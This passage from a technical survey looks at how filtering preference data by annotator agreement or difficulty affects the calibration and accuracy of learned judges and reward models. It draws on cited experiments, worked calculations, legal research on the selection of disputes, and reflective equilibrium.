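Instead of changing the training data, a developer can recalibrate the finished judge. This uses a separate labelled set to fit a simple function, such as a temperature, that turns the judge's confidence into a better estimate. The quality of the correction depends on that set. If the developer applies the same agreement filter to it, 63% of the votes will be in favour when the judge's confidence is 63%, and the measured calibration error will be zero. But the same judge is 27 points underconfident on the full set of pairs.

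Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated this problem in image classifiers. They define a set's difficulty as the number of examples the model gets wrong divided by the number it gets right. Their original calibration set had a difficulty of 0.27, or 79% accuracy. They picked images from it to make easier and harder sets, fitted two recalibration methods to each, and tested on ordinary images. Calibration was good when a set's difficulty was close to the original's and poor when it was very different.

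Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. If the developer discards 800 of the correct cases to make the set harder, 100 right and 100 wrong remain, and recalibrating on them will lower the reported confidence to 50%, even though 90% was accurate for the original cases. The developer has again selected cases using their labels. As a remedy, Zou and colleagues fit one correction on the original set and another on a set with ten errors for every correct case, then blend the two according to the model's average confidence on the new data.

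The best evidence for judges comes from *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). Afrin and Shihab asked language models for the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including school maths, reading comprehension and programming. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another. The table covers eight small judges and 448 combinations of judge and tasks. Platt scaling is like temperature scaling but also adds a constant. The last column gives the share of combinations in which the correction increased the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

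| Correction | Calibration error | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | – |
| Temperature from one other task | 28.1% | 13% |
| Temperature from all other tasks | 27.1% | 17% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | 37.1% | 34% |
| Temperature from 16 labels on the target task | 25.4% | 9% |

A correction fitted to 16 labels from the target task worked slightly better than one borrowed from another task, but the remaining error was large. Each test used only 24 cases, so the calibration errors are reliable only as averages. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with better probabilities. Platt scaling fitted to another task worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 target labels improved it by the same amount.

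Afrin and Shihab also tried reweighting the source examples to resemble the target task. This worked on artificial data with enough overlap but made no difference on the real tasks. The source and target texts there were so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. A filter that gives unanimous pairs no chance of selection creates much the same problem.

Unlabelled examples from the target task can't correct the judge's confidence either. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks that look identical without labels. Answers are right a quarter of the time in one and three-quarters of the time in the other, so any single reported probability is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A developer who has filtered out unanimous pairs therefore needs some labelled ordinary pairs to correct the judge's confidence.

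Training a judge to report vote shares is an alternative to correcting it afterwards. *Judging with Confidence* rewards a judge with $1-(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is its reported probability that B is better and $y$ is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when $q$ equals the share of votes for B. The votes in this experiment came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas.

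| Base model | Calibration error, untrained | With temperature scaling | Trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.9% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.0% | 15.3% | 10.2% |

Temperature scaling did slightly better for one model and clearly worse for the other. Training also raised agreement with the majority vote, from 81% to 87% for Gemma and from 74% to 86% for Qwen, while temperature scaling left agreement almost unchanged. But this reward would not protect a judge from the effects of an agreement filter. On the pairs that survive in the three-annotator calculation, the reward would be highest at 63% confidence. The trained judges in the table had only one vote per pair, so their data could not be filtered by agreement.

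Other recent measurements of calibration vary with the test. *WildReward* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to its reward model on half of a test set and measured an error of only 2.8% on the other half, so the calibration data matched the test data in difficulty. *RewardUQ* found errors below 10% for reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident about the rest. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance that a solution would succeed, especially when the problem was harder or a weaker model wrote the solution. Recalibration removed most of this bias.

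None of these measurements compares a judge trained with unanimous pairs to one trained without them, so the drop to 63% remains a prediction. The drop may also be hard to see in practice, because many judges are already overconfident. Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref model, trained on majority labels, was about 10 points too confident on average. Removing unanimous pairs could lower its average confidence to the right level and reduce the overall calibration error, while leaving the judge too unsure about pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

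## Whether training on hard cases harms ordinary ones

Dropping unanimous pairs reversed no verdicts in the three-annotator calculation, because the judge could learn the right order for each kind of pair. Real judges generalise from cues that many pairs share, such as length, formatting or factual errors. A correctness filter can change whether such a cue indicates the better or the worse member of a pair, and the judge may then get ordinary cases wrong. Few experiments test this on judges, so most of the evidence comes from classifiers, question-answering systems, models that solve problems and a translation model.

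### How a filter reverses a cue

The figures in this part are calculated from a hypothetical example. Suppose a reference model always prefers the longer of two answers, and its choice matches the label on 800 of 1,000 pairs. A filter that drops all 800 leaves 200 pairs, and the shorter answer is labeled better in all of them. A judge trained on those 200 pairs with no cue but length would learn to prefer short answers, and would be right on only 20% of ordinary pairs. Milder filters drop only some of the 800.

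| Share of the 800 dropped | Pairs the longer answer wins | Pairs the shorter answer wins | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 75% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| All | 0 | 200 | 0% |

When the filter drops 75% of the pairs that length gets right, length carries no information, and beyond that it favors the wrong response in most of the remaining pairs. For a cue that is right in a share $a$ of pairs, this turning point comes when the filter drops a share $2 - 1/a$ of the pairs the cue gets right. Weaker cues therefore reverse first, at 33% for a cue that is right 60% of the time, compared with 95% for one that is right 95% of the time.

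If a second cue is available, a judge trained on filtered data can choose as well as one trained on every pair and still report the wrong confidence. Suppose the winner is the more factually accurate answer in 85% of pairs, whether the winner is long or short, and the filter drops 90% of the pairs in which the longer answer wins. The filtered judge learns a strong preference for accurate answers and a weaker one for short answers. Both judges give accuracy more weight than length, so both pick the more accurate answer and are right 85% of the time. But when the more accurate answer is also the longer one, it wins 96% of the time and the filtered judge gives it a 69% chance. When the more accurate answer is the shorter one, it wins 59% of the time and the filtered judge gives it a 93% chance.

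Whether the reversal does harm depends on whether the cue tracks answer quality. If annotators chose long answers only because they looked thorough, a developer may want the judge to stop relying on length. If the longer answers in the pool really were more complete, the judge loses a valid cue. The filter removes the same pairs in both cases.

### Filtered training sets for language inference

The early experiments used small language models and tasks with a fixed set of labels. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, separately on all 550,000 examples in SNLI, on the 182,000 left after filtering with AFLite, and on a random 182,000. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on tests that other researchers built independently of SNLI.

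| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared word sequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Stress test, reasoning | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| World knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

The large gains are all on HANS, which tests whether a model labels one sentence as following from another just because the two share words. Le Bras and colleagues scored only the HANS examples where the second sentence does not follow, so word overlap always points to the wrong answer. A model could do well on these examples by ignoring overlap or by treating it as evidence that the second sentence does not follow. The latter is a real possibility because AFLite had tended to remove examples with a lot of overlap. Scores on the HANS examples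 where the second sentence does follow would help distinguish the two explanations.

Le Bras and colleagues' headline figure is a fall in RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI from 92.6% to 62.6%. This is not evidence of harm to ordinary cases, because they filtered the test examples as well as the training examples. Human accuracy on the filtered test examples also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter, AFLite, may remove some genuinely easy examples along with those that contain misleading cues.

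In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) did test on ordinary examples. They recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to the correct label after each pass through the training data. They called an example hard to learn if this probability stayed low, and ambiguous if it fluctuated a lot. They then trained new models on the hardest third, the most ambiguous third or a random third of each dataset. The table shows accuracy on unfiltered examples from the same source.

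| Training data | SNLI | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 89.8 | 92.7 |
| Hardest third | 91.8 | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 |

In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Training on ambiguous examples gave better results than training on random ones on all three datasets, and on one dataset even training on the hardest third scored only 0.3 points below training on a random third. This is good evidence that removing easy examples need not harm accuracy on ordinary ones. It is less clear that an agreement filter would have the same effect, because Swayamdipta and colleagues found that human agreement rises with the model's average probability for the correct label and, once that average is accounted for, has little connection with how much the probability fluctuates.

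The result also depended on how much data remained. On WinoGrande, a dataset of about 40,000 commonsense problems, training on the most ambiguous quarter worked well, but a model trained on the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance, even after several restarts. A random 17% was enough for the model to learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones, the model learned and beat the one trained on random examples. Accuracy fell again when they replaced too many.

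### Questions written to defeat a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) found clearer harm. Paid workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Some, chosen at random, saw a model's answers and earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong, while the others wrote questions with no model involved.

The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number from each passage. The first contained questions that had defeated BERT, a language model from 2018. The second was drawn at random from all the questions written to defeat BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained standard questions. Comparing the first two sets comes close to testing a correctness filter, because the same workers wrote both under the same incentives.

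The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the stored answer. The last two columns use questions that earlier researchers collected to make RoBERTa answer incorrectly.

| Training questions | BERT, standard questions | RoBERTa, standard questions | BERT, adversarial questions | RoBERTa, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated BERT | 47.5 | 67.9 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
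| Random attempts | 62.4 | 72.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 |
| Standard | 68.6 | 74.4 | 9.1 | 12.8 |

Keeping only the successful questions in the training data lowered BERT's score on standard questions by 15 points and RoBERTa's by 5, with no clear gain on the adversarial ones. BERT's results had a standard deviation of 10 points over ten runs, so RoBERTa's 5-point drop is the more reliable figure. On nine of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on six it did better by more than 10 points.

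One likely cause is that the kinds of question changed. In one sample, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those BERT had got wrong. Errors in the stored answers may also have contributed, since a model's correct answer can be marked wrong because of them. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of anyone with too many errors, but some errors probably remained.

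Adding 23,100 questions from an existing dataset to the training data removed the harm on held-out questions from that dataset. RoBERTa scored about 73% on them whether it also trained on the workers' standard questions or on the ones that had defeated BERT. On the workers' standard questions, however, it scored 75.0% when trained with the standard set and 58.3% when trained with the set that had defeated BERT. The ordinary data therefore protected accuracy on similar questions, but not on all ordinary ones.

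### Scarce and plentiful data

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) offers a general theory of when to keep hard examples, based on a simple classifier that learns a straight boundary between two classes. Examples are harder the closer they lie to the boundary. Keeping the hardest examples beats random selection when there are many examples per parameter. When there are few, it does worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest is better.

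Easy examples give the classifier the rough direction of the boundary, and hard ones fix its exact position. With few examples, a classifier trained only on hard ones overfits their details before it has learned the rough direction. When Sorscher and colleagues trained an image classifier on different amounts of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they also found that it was better to keep easy examples when there was little data and hard ones when there was more.

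Earlier experiments on the same photographs fit this account. In *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, Kishida and Nakayama (2019) measured how early in training a network learned each image. Removing hard images reduced accuracy more than removing easy ones, but accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed too many easy images. They explain this with a set of dog photographs that contains many white dogs and few black ones. The white dogs are easy and mostly redundant, but they are common in the test set, so a network that never learns them makes many mistakes.

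Their best method removed easy images in steps of 10% of the dataset and remeasured easiness after each step. Once only a few white dogs remained, they would no longer be so easy, and the method would stop removing them. On ImageNet, a much larger image set, this beat random removal by about 1.1 points when 30% of the images were gone. The filters for DeepSeek-GRM and R3 used a fixed reference model, which gives no such protection.

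A recent successor, *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026), makes the case for hard examples more precise for a linear classifier with $N$ input features and $P$ examples, where $P$ is much larger than $N$. With squared-error loss, training on all the examples gives an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{N/P}$, while training on only the $2N$ hardest gives one that shrinks like $N/P$, the best possible rate. With 40 features and 40,000 examples, training on only the 80 hardest would reduce the error from around 3% to around 0.1%, ignoring constants. The test examples are an ordinary random draw, so in this setting extreme filtering improves accuracy on ordinary cases.

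The result needs conditions that judges may not meet:

- Every label follows the true rule, even right next to the boundary. In preference data, pairs near the boundary are close calls, and their labels are the least reliable.
- The measure of difficulty matches the true rule. When data are scarce and the match is imperfect, Dohmatob finds that training on everything can be best.
- The slow rate for full training is typical of losses such as squared error. The Bradley-Terry loss belongs to a different class, so a reward model may have less to gain.

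*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) presents a similar theory, in which the benefit depends on the quality of both the labels and the selection rule, and confirms its predictions on ImageNet. Neither theory gives a simple threshold for judges. A pretrained language model has billions of parameters but has already learned a great deal about good answers, so the ratio of preference pairs to parameters is a poor guide to whether its data are scarce.

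### Hard-example mining

A developer can also use hard-example mining, which keeps every example but gives most of the training time to those the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. One version, focal loss, multiplies an example's usual loss by $(1-q)^\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, the multiplier is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $q$ is 0.9. Another version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), trains only on the examples with the highest current losses.

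*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) compared these methods on 12 tasks of spotting an object in a photograph. The hard examples had misleading surroundings, such as a cow standing on a road or a street with no cars. Ordinary training scored 0.865 on the hard examples, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CVaR scored 0.873 and focal loss 0.857, so hard-example mining barely changed the result. The best method, which scored 0.911, used labels for the surroundings to divide the photographs into groups and minimised the loss on the worst group.

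Methods that did better on hard examples tended to do worse on easy ones. There was no such trade-off in calibration, where ordinary training was among the best methods on both kinds of example and CVaR was by far the worst. For judges, these results suggest that knowing which cue is misleading may be more useful than giving extra weight to every error. They also support the expectation that concentrating on errors can make confidence less reliable even where accuracy hardly changes.

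### Recent language models trained at one level of difficulty

Experiments on larger models have not settled whether training on hard cases harms performance on ordinary ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing that has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model but compares a model's ability with a question's difficulty instead of comparing the scores of two answers. They sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others.

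Kordi and colleagues found that training helped most on neighbouring difficulty levels, and helped less as the gap between training and test levels grew. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest levels made the model less accurate on easy questions than it had been with no extra training. These experiments restricted the training data more than most filters do, because each training set covered a single level and was small. A tenth of the maths set GSM8K is about 130 problems. The researchers did not test mixtures of levels.

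*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It compares five models, each trained by reinforcement learning on problems from one of five difficulty levels. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best on a test with equal numbers of problems from every level, and they could still solve simple problems. This agrees with the maths results of Pikus and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning.

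The training method may explain much of the difference. Kordi and colleagues trained models to reproduce given answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning usually changes a language model's internal representations only slightly, which would help preserve its performance on easy problems. But models trained on hard problems for long enough began to forget easy ones.

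They showed the same process in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then used reinforcement learning on mostly rare digits. The share of test images that the classifier got right at least once in several attempts rose at first. It then fell as errors on the common digits increased, so a developer who stopped training early would have seen only the benefit.

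Other work on reasoning models points to further limits:

- The developers of the reasoning model MiMo found that removing every problem the model always solved made training unstable. According to *MiMo* (2025), they moved these problems to a separate pool and drew from it with 10% probability, which stabilised training.
- In *Shorter but not Worse* (2025), keeping moderately easy maths problems in the training mix helped to keep a model's reasoning short.
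- In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on fairly hard problems when its training data left out the two hardest levels. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full data, so the smaller dataset does not explain the gain.

### A translation task where hard cases were better

The strongest recent evidence for training on hard cases comes from translation. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, wanted a translation model to use the terms in a supplied glossary. Spanish-speaking programmers, for example, say "pull request" in English, but a model may produce "solicitud de extracción". Liao and Melero had an earlier version of their model translate each training text without the glossary. They called a text easy if the translation contained every required term, and hard if it missed at least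 one.

They then trained the same base model on six mixtures, each with 76,000 terminology examples and the same other translation data. As the share of hard examples rose from 0 to 100%, the model's accuracy on required terms rose from 78.7% to 89.9%. The mixture with 25% hard examples achieved 71% of this gain. Adding hard examples did not reduce general translation quality, which was lowest with only easy examples. The largest gain, 15.7 points, was in translation from English to Russian, although the terminology data contained no Russian.

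In an easy example, the model can produce the right term from habit without reading the glossary, but in a hard one it must follow the glossary to be correct. Removing the easy examples therefore stops habit from competing with the glossary as a cue during training. Following the glossary is also correct in every easy case, so what the model learns from hard examples still works on easy ones. In the length example, by contrast, the rule that fits the hard pairs gives the wrong answer for most ordinary pairs.

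For a developer deciding whether to filter, the difference from random selection is smaller. A judge trained on a random sample of terminology examples scored 1.3 points below one trained only on hard examples, because the original pool already contained many hard ones. On translation from English to German, the judge trained on the random sample did slightly better, at 93.0% compared with 92.3%. Most of the 11-point range is the gap between training sets with hard examples and a set with none, which few developers would choose.

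### Which judges resemble which experiments

A judge that checks answers against a supplied reference or a precise rubric is most like the translation model. If the rubric requires a source for every claim, that rule applies to easy and hard cases alike. Hard cases can train the judge to apply the rubric instead of relying on an answer's surface features, and the rule it learns should still work on easy cases. But this requires the labels to follow the rubric. If annotators overlooked it in close cases, filtering out the easy cases would leave a larger share of wrong labels in the training data.

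A general reward model has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and other qualities rather than apply a single rule of this kind, and the right balance may differ between close pairs and clear ones. The question-answering results are a better guide to the risk here, because selecting a model's failures changed the mix of questions and reduced accuracy on standard ones. Label noise adds to the risk. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked examples that their method had flagged, mainly because the model gave the dataset's label a low probability, and found that 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI were mislabelled or ambiguous. Preference data probably contain more such cases, since many pairs have no clearly correct label. Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement judge was the least accurate of their four, which is consistent with this concern.

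Judges also differ in how they are trained. Those that reason in words and learn by reinforcement learning resemble the maths models, so a short run on hard cases may leave their easy judgments intact. Reward models usually learn directly from labels, as the classifiers did. The amount of change to the model may matter too, since in the R3 results the loss on Chat was less consistent when training changed fewer parameters.

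A judge can improve on hard cases and still become less accurate overall. With the smaller and harder training set, the fully trained R3 judges lost an average of 2.8 points on Chat and gained 1.2 on Chat Hard. If a judge were used only on these two kinds of comparison, the version trained on the harder set would be less accurate overall whenever more than about 30% of them resembled Chat. That threshold could be higher for filtering alone, because training on less data may also have lowered accuracy.

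## What easy agreement reveals about human values

To judge ordinary cases well, a judge has to know how much each quality of an answer matters compared with the others. One argument for keeping easy cases is that they provide most of the evidence about this relative importance. When two answers differ in something people care strongly about, annotators usually agree at once. If one answer gives safe advice for treating a burn and the other gives advice that would make the burn worse, annotators choose the safe advice, even if the other answer is better written. They mostly disagree about pairs that don't differ in anything so important, so their votes depend on lesser matters such as length, tone or layout. A judge trained only on disputed pairs would learn much more about these minor preferences than about what people care about most.

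### Harm and style in a filtered dataset

The figures in this part are calculated. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and an answer's score rises by 5 points for each unit of harm avoided and by 1 point for each unit of style. In half of a pool of 10,000 pairs, the two answers differ by one unit of harm and are equal in style. In the other half, they differ by one unit of style and are equally safe. An annotator then prefers the safer answer 99.3% of the time in a harm pair, and the better-written answer 73.1% of the time in a style pair.

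Three annotators vote on every pair, and the developer drops the unanimous ones. About 100 of the 5,000 harm pairs remain, compared with about 2,950 of the 5,000 style pairs. Harm pairs fall from half of the data to about 3%.

Removing the easy cases also makes people appear to care less about harm than they do. Every remaining harm pair contains a dissenting vote, so about a third of the votes on these pairs favour the more harmful answer, compared with 0.7% in the full pool. A judge trained on the individual votes learns a 66% preference for the safer answer, a weight of 0.68, and a 58% preference for style, a weight of 0.31. It therefore weights harm 2.2 times as heavily as style, when it should weight harm five times as heavily.

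The same calculation for other weights shows that the more a quality matters, the more of its evidence disappears.

| True weight | Pairs that survive | Weight learned from the surviving votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.69 |

The learned weight cannot exceed 0.69, because at most two-thirds of the votes on a surviving pair can agree. Above a true weight of about 3, the judge can barely distinguish a quality that matters a lot from one that matters most.

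Dropping unanimous pairs reversed no verdicts in the earlier three-annotator calculation, but it can reverse them when an answer is better on one quality and worse on another. Suppose an answer is one unit more harmful than its rival and three units better in style. With the true weights, it scores 2 points below the rival, and 12% of annotators would choose it. The filtered judge scores it 0.25 points above the rival and gives it a 56% chance of winning.

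This result depends on harm and style never conflicting in the pool. If some pairs set one unit of harm against five units of style, annotators would split evenly on them. The filter would keep three-quarters of those pairs, still evenly split, and the judge would learn from them that one unit of harm is worth five of style. The distortion is therefore worst when few pairs set an important quality against an advantage large enough to make the choice close.

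Majority labels avoid the distortion, at least on average. A judge trained on the majority labels of the surviving pairs would learn weights of 5 and 1. Majority labels on the full pool would give it weights of 8.9 and 1.5, which are further from individual annotators' preferences because a panel of three is more decisive than one person.

But the judge would have only about 100 harm pairs to learn from, and the expected number in which the majority chose the more harmful answer is 0.7. About half the time there would be no such pairs, so the data would set no upper limit on the weight of harm, and its final value would depend on details such as when training stopped. With one such pair the weight would be 4.6, and with two it would be 3.9. By contrast, the 15,000 individual votes on harm pairs in the full pool include about 100 dissents, enough to estimate the weight with a typical error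 of 0.1.

Keeping only unanimous pairs instead would raise the share of harm pairs to about 70%. In theory, this triples both weights and so preserves their ratio. But 5,000 harm pairs would almost never include one with three votes for the more harmful answer, so the data would be enough to tell that harm matters a great deal, but not how much.

There is only slight evidence of the same pattern in real judges. In Gooding and Mansoor's experiment with summaries, the judge trained on low-agreement pairs tracked factual consistency much less closely than the one trained on high-agreement pairs, although noisy labels could also explain this.

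### How settled clear preferences are

The argument from easy agreement also assumes that clear choices express preferences people would stand by. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this, in which some participants judged the same answers twice. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

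The ten people chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had originally called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six if strong and slight preferences were equally stable. The evidence is weaker still because there were only ten people, and each person's choices may resemble one another.

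If the percentages are accurate, they imply that slight preferences make much noisier labels. Suppose each person has a settled favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$ on each occasion. The two choices then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A match rate of 74% implies that $q$ is about 85%, and a match rate of 59% implies about 71%. Nearly three in ten "slightly better" labels would then be wrong even as a record of that one person's taste. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 usable judgments.

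Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the test measures how settled a preference is, not how widely people share it. One person can be sure of a preference while others are equally sure of the opposite. Annotators can also all choose the same answer when each only slightly prefers it. An agreement filter would drop that pair and might keep one on which annotators strongly disagreed.

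Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some recorded preferences are not genuine. They draw on decades of survey research, which has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving answers known as non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and a different wording would have led to a different preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think judgments about clear differences in quality are probably stable, and worry more about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

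They looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. These counts cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

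In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing. When one prompt was meaningfully more harmful than the other, annotators rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in only 8% of cases. People were fairly reliable about which of two prompts was worse, even though they sometimes gave equivalent prompts very different scores.

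A case can seem easy for two different reasons. In the burn example, one answer is obviously better. In the greeting example, nothing is at stake in choosing between two polite replies to "Hello", so annotators may guess. With three annotators, an agreement filter keeps three-quarters of the pairs on which people guess but only 2% of the harm pairs in the calculation. If 1,000 pairs of interchangeable greetings were added to that pool, about 750 would remain after filtering, along with about 100 harm pairs. A developer who wants to remove trivial cases would do better to filter by content than by agreement.

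In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the same is true of pairs of answers, many dissenting votes on harm may come from people without settled views. An agreement filter that keeps only disputed pairs would raise the share of dissenting votes on harm from less than 1% in the full pool to a third.

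Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. They also consider a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, that annotators were careless, but reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. When the content is trivial, the cause matters little for a learned judge, because a careless vote is as uninformative as a vote with no opinion behind it.

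### Contested cases in court

Legal scholars have studied a similar selection problem for decades. Most disputes settle, and courts rule on the rest. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) proposed that the cases that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind this claim. Each dispute has a position on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the conduct falls on the wrong side of the standard. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the case's position with some error. The plaintiff puts the chance of a win for the plaintiff at $P_p$, and the defendant puts the same chance at $P_d$. They go to trial if

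$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

where $C$ is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, $S$ is their combined cost of settling, and $J$ is the sum in dispute.

Suppose the claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost $20,000 more than settling. The parties go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation further in the defendant's favour, their estimates are 50% and 16%, so they go to trial. If both place the case two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, their estimates become 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. The parties disagree about the facts by the same amount each time, but they go to trial only when the case is close.

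As the parties' estimates become more accurate, only the closest disputes reach trial, and the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of them. The prediction is the same wherever the law sets its standard, so the win rate at trial would not show whether the law favours plaintiffs.

An agreement filter with two annotators has exactly this effect, since every surviving pair has one vote for each answer, whatever people's preferences are.

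Klerman and Lee report that evidence from real courts has largely confirmed that tried cases are unrepresentative, but has given only modest support to the prediction of a 50% win rate. Newer models imply that researchers can learn something about the law from win rates.

Some data raise doubts even about the general claim. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York had very similar distributions and nearly equal averages. This could mean that selection has little or no effect, although broader versions of the standard models can also explain the data. It is less doubtful that an agreement filter selects cases, since the developer chooses the rule and can count what it removes.

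The legal scholar Frederick Schauer considers how this selection affects the rules that courts make in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). A court that decides a case also sets a rule for many later cases, most of which it will never see. Schauer argues that courts tend to treat the dispute in front of them as typical. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common an event is when an example comes easily to mind, and having to resolve a dispute makes it especially vivid.

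The way cases are selected for court makes the problem worse. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is usually a good rule, but if only the other 1% of cases reach court, judges will think it works badly and keep changing it. In Schauer's words, they mistake "the edges of a rule for its center". Courts are slow to correct the error because once a rule gives a clear answer for a type of case, even a wrong one, parties have less reason to litigate it.

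One of Schauer's examples is a 1999 US Supreme Court decision about expert witnesses. The expert had testified that a defect caused a tire to fail, although the tire was bald and had been badly repaired. The Court responded with a rule suited to bogus experts, without data on how many experts in future cases would be bogus. Schauer presents such examples as proof that the distortion can happen, and he does not claim to know how often it does.

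*When Hard Cases Make Bad Law* (Shahshahani, 2025) also argues that strict limits on who may sue can distort the law by leaving courts to make it mainly in hard cases. The paper adds that a rigid legal system may then end up with bad rules instead of generally good ones.

Human and learned judges both see a selected sample of cases, but it can mislead them for different reasons. Human judges know from daily life that most people keep their contracts and most drivers stop at red lights. Schauer thinks a vivid case can distort their decisions despite this knowledge. A learned judge is not distracted by vivid cases, but its training loss is computed only on the pairs in its training set. Unless it learned about ordinary cases elsewhere, it cannot correct the impression that disputes give.

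Schauer's suggested remedies include delaying a general rule until a court has seen many examples, and leaving some rules to bodies that can survey the whole range of cases. He writes that nobody should judge how well a speed limit works only from the drivers who challenge their tickets. In preference data, a random sample of all pairs provides that wider view.

### Confident judgments as fixed points

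Moral philosophy offers an argument for relying on easy cases. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit together. They first select the judgments worth using, which Rawls called considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he proposed discarding judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence. He also required that people have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly.

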